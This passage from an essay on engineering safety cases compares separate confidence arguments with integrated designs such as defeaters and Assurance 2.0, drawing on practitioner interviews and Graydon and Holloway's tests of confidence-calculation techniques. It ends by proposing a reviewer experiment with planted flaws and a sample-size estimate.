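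|---|---|
| Peer or independent review | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining every reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Assurance 2.0 | 2 or fewer |
| Calculation with Bayesian networks | 2 or fewer |
| Calculation with Dempster–Shafer theory, which treats doubt and disbelief separately | 2 or fewer |

Four times as many participants had used defeaters as had used separate confidence arguments, although 15 of the 19 had experience with GSN. Diemert suggests that defeaters fit easily into existing practice and let people express doubts they previously had no formal way to record.

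The sample is another possible explanation. Diemert helped to develop a version of eliminative argumentation, and he recruited largely from his own contacts. Only four participants were in the United Kingdom, where SCSC publishes its guidance recommending confidence arguments. The interviewer also asked open questions instead of reading out a list of methods, so some people may have used confidence arguments without mentioning them. Every topic in the final list had come up by the 18th interview, which suggests that more interviews would have added few new topics, but that doesn't make the proportions reliable.

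Popularity is weak evidence of quality. Every participant had used review, but one thought people rely on peer review too much.

The most striking evidence for defeaters is one participant's account. The participant's organisation had produced a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed before, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. But looking for defeaters in effect meant rereading its work for faults, and the team might have found many of the same problems by doing that in any notation. The participant did not describe a comparison with separate confidence arguments.

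Participants also ran into the difficulties that critics predict. Some didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters. They contrasted this with failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and has criteria for when to stop. Participants disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the argument. Some thought a record of solved problems adds confidence, and others worried that it would attract unfair criticism from readers who don't know the technique.

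Nine of the 19 wondered how anyone could be sure that a method for assessing confidence had given a trustworthy result, a problem Diemert labels "confidence in confidence". This is the same regress, as working engineers encounter it, and they raised it about defeaters as well as calculations. Thirteen named extra work as a barrier.

Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, though three had also seen it harm particular projects. This is a reason to assess confidence in some way, but it doesn't favour either design.

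### Worked examples as evidence

Participants had much stronger views about methods that calculate confidence. Thirteen had a negative opinion of them and only one had a positive opinion. Graydon and Holloway's 2016 review for NASA gives good grounds for this distrust.

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's worked example. They then altered the example, keeping the proposers' formulas and weights where they could, so that the proposers couldn't easily accuse them of misusing the technique. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. Two of the others came without an example they could reproduce, and the example for the last one wasn't suitable for altering.

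One technique, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network. In their example, a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the developers had identified all the hazards:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
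| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone with almost no trust in the hazard list would still be 86% confident that the system was safe. Assurance 2.0 would treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply by 0.001, which brings that confidence close to zero.

The results of the technique by Ayoub and colleagues depend on how hazards are grouped, which shouldn't matter. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument over 21 hazards, with poor evidence about one of them. The calculated sufficiency of the whole argument was 0.765, only slightly below the 0.801 calculated when that evidence was good. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the figure fell to 0.079. Counts of eliminated defeaters have the same fault to a lesser degree.

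A third example is closer to the dispute about separate confidence arguments. Nair and colleagues devised a technique that builds a confidence argument for each item of evidence from the answers to standard questions. For a hazard log, the questions ask:

- whether the person who checked the log is different from the person who wrote it
- whether the manager responsible is identified
- whether there are records of who attended the hazard workshops
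- whether there is information on the competence of the staff.

Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one of whom writes the log while the other checks it. The answer to every question can still be yes, because there is plenty of information on their competence, even though all of it is bad. The technique would then give very high confidence in the log.

Nair and colleagues' pattern has at least 51 GSN elements for each item of evidence, compared with 11 in the 2011 template before any deficits are added. A safety argument that cites 100 items of evidence would need at least 5,100 elements. The critics' complaints about size and lack of insight both apply to this real proposal. But a better fourth question, such as whether the staff are competent, would remove the absurd result, so the example is mainly evidence against filling in confidence arguments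 by rote.

Graydon and Holloway's broader finding is that proposers usually offer an illustration with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. They found only two techniques that anyone had tried to evaluate with people:

- Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge argument steps on a five-point scale. The technique's answers differed from the students' by about one point, which is roughly how much the students differed from themselves when they judged the same step twice. This is encouraging, but the researchers used the same answers to tune the technique and to test it.
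- Nair and colleagues gave a presentation to 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that their approach would make assessments more accurate. The survey measured the experts' opinion of the technique and not how accurate it was.

None of this applies directly to the choice between a two-layer and an integrated design, because Hawkins and colleagues attach no numbers to confidence, and Graydon and Holloway did not examine eliminative argumentation or Assurance 2.0. But by Graydon and Holloway's standard of proof, a single plausible example can't show that a method works in general, and the insulin pump, the keypad and the newly installed light are each just one such example. Graydon co-wrote the 2011 paper, so his later standard also counts against his earlier evidence.

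### What authors have chosen recently

Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) extend the two-layer design in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* by adding a separate argument about how people will use and maintain a system. They think most guidance on safety cases concentrates on design and serves operators poorly. Their *operational claim point* looks like an ACP on the diagram and marks each place where the safety argument depends on something that has to stay true in service.

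In their version of the insulin pump argument, the hazard list has an ACP, which leads to an argument that the designers identified the hazards, and an operational claim point, which leads to an argument that somebody will identify any new hazards that arise in use. Another operational claim point, on the definition of routine use, leads to an argument about training and check-ups. Outside hospital, children and newly diagnosed patients have a follow-up every three months, and established patients every twelve.

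This supports separation better than the corrupted word-processor file does, because the two arguments have different readers. A clinic that trains patients has little use for the details of the pump's design. But the evidence is again a set of illustrations, and Fenn and colleagues leave evaluation with designers and operators to future work. They published more examples in *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (2025). They also plan to consider putting operational claim points on confidence arguments, which would attach a third layer of argument to the second.

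Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that existing notations are good enough and that a better process would do more to improve safety cases. He wants to correct three bad habits: looking only for favourable evidence, writing the case after the design is finished, and treating it as paperwork. His method keeps the risk, confidence and operational arguments separate. After writing each level of the risk argument, safety case authors must look for rebutting, undercutting and other challenges to it before continuing. A new level is only a proposal until it has survived this search. Authors write a confidence argument only for specific elements that need one.

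The 2011 paper's lead author has therefore combined separate confidence arguments with the search for doubts that is central to the integrated designs. He illustrates the method with a simplified infusion pump but doesn't compare the method with any other. If he is right about process, the team that found 25 problems may have done so mostly because it decided to look for faults, which an author can do in either design.

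*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* instead applies Assurance 2.0 to an "inability" argument, which claims that an AI system isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. Somebody deciding whether to release the system wants to know how likely that claim is to be true. The paper suggests that a probability could help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. That would give practitioners the stopping rule they say they lack, but the rule would rely on a number, and most of those interviewed distrust such numbers. Applying one method to one argument shows that the method is usable, but not whether separate confidence arguments would have exposed the same doubts with less effort.

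### An experiment that could decide

Diemert and colleagues ask for controlled experiments that also report how much effort a method takes. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar conclusions. An experiment comparing the two designs could measure effort and make both checks.

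The researchers would invent two medical devices of similar complexity, such as an insulin pump and a ventilator, and prepare a file of design documents, hazard analyses and test reports for each. Authors would write three versions of each safety case from the same facts. One would have a separate confidence argument and one would be integrated. The third would be an ordinary argument with carefully stated premises and short written justifications, because critics say reviewers would learn just as much from a better main argument. Several authors should write each version, so that one person's skill doesn't decide the result.

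Next, the researchers would plant the same 12 flaws in every version. For example:

- The hazard list omits a hazard that the design documents reveal.
- The testers ran an old version of the software.
- The definition of a "commanded" infusion doesn't exclude commands from an attacker.
- Two supposedly independent tests rely on the same faulty test oracle.
- The author dismisses a serious doubt for a poor reason.

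Reviewers should be able to find some of these flaws in the argument itself and others only by comparing it with the file. Otherwise a design would score well for displaying the doubts its author had recorded, even if it distracted reviewers from the ones nobody had written down. Some copies should contain no planted flaws, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

Each reviewer would assess both devices, each presented in a different design, with the designs and their order chosen at random. Comparing each reviewer's two assessments would reduce the effect of differences in skill between reviewers. The researchers would record which flaws each reviewer found, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer would accept the system. Software could also record which ACPs and hidden defeaters reviewers opened, to show whether they skip the material that a design lets them skip.

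A study comparing the designs needs to report flaws found and time taken separately. Suppose reviewers find nine of the 12 flaws in six hours with one design, and seven in three hours with the other. They find more flaws per hour with the second design, but a regulator approving an insulin pump may care more about the two extra flaws they miss.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two designs it is approximately

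*n* = 7.84 × *s*² / *d*²

where *d* is the average difference in the share of flaws found and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference from one reviewer to another. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* is 0.30 and one design raises detection from 50% to 65%, the experiment needs about 32 reviewers. If it raises detection only to 55%, the experiment needs about 280, which is unrealistic in such a small profession. A feasible experiment could therefore find a large advantage but not rule out a small one. Two devices and 24 flaws are also a narrow base, so other researchers would need to repeat it with different systems.

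Both designs are also meant to help authors notice problems, which reviewing finished cases doesn't test. In a second experiment, teams would receive a file with the flaws already in it and write a safety case in an assigned design. The researchers would count the flaws each team found and the hours it spent. To test Hawkins's view, they would have half of the teams using each design stop after every level and search for challenges. If that instruction affected the results more than the design did, process would matter more than notation.

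Some teams could also start with a list of doubts from a language model, since finding defeaters is one of the most laborious parts of an integrated design. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the rules of eliminative argumentation in 2024, but far more capable models have replaced it, so the results are a poor guide to how much work this help would add or save now. Somebody still has to judge each suggestion, and at five minutes each, 200 would take almost 17 hours. A model can suggest assurance deficits for a confidence argument just as easily, so the researchers would need teams with and without its help in both designs.
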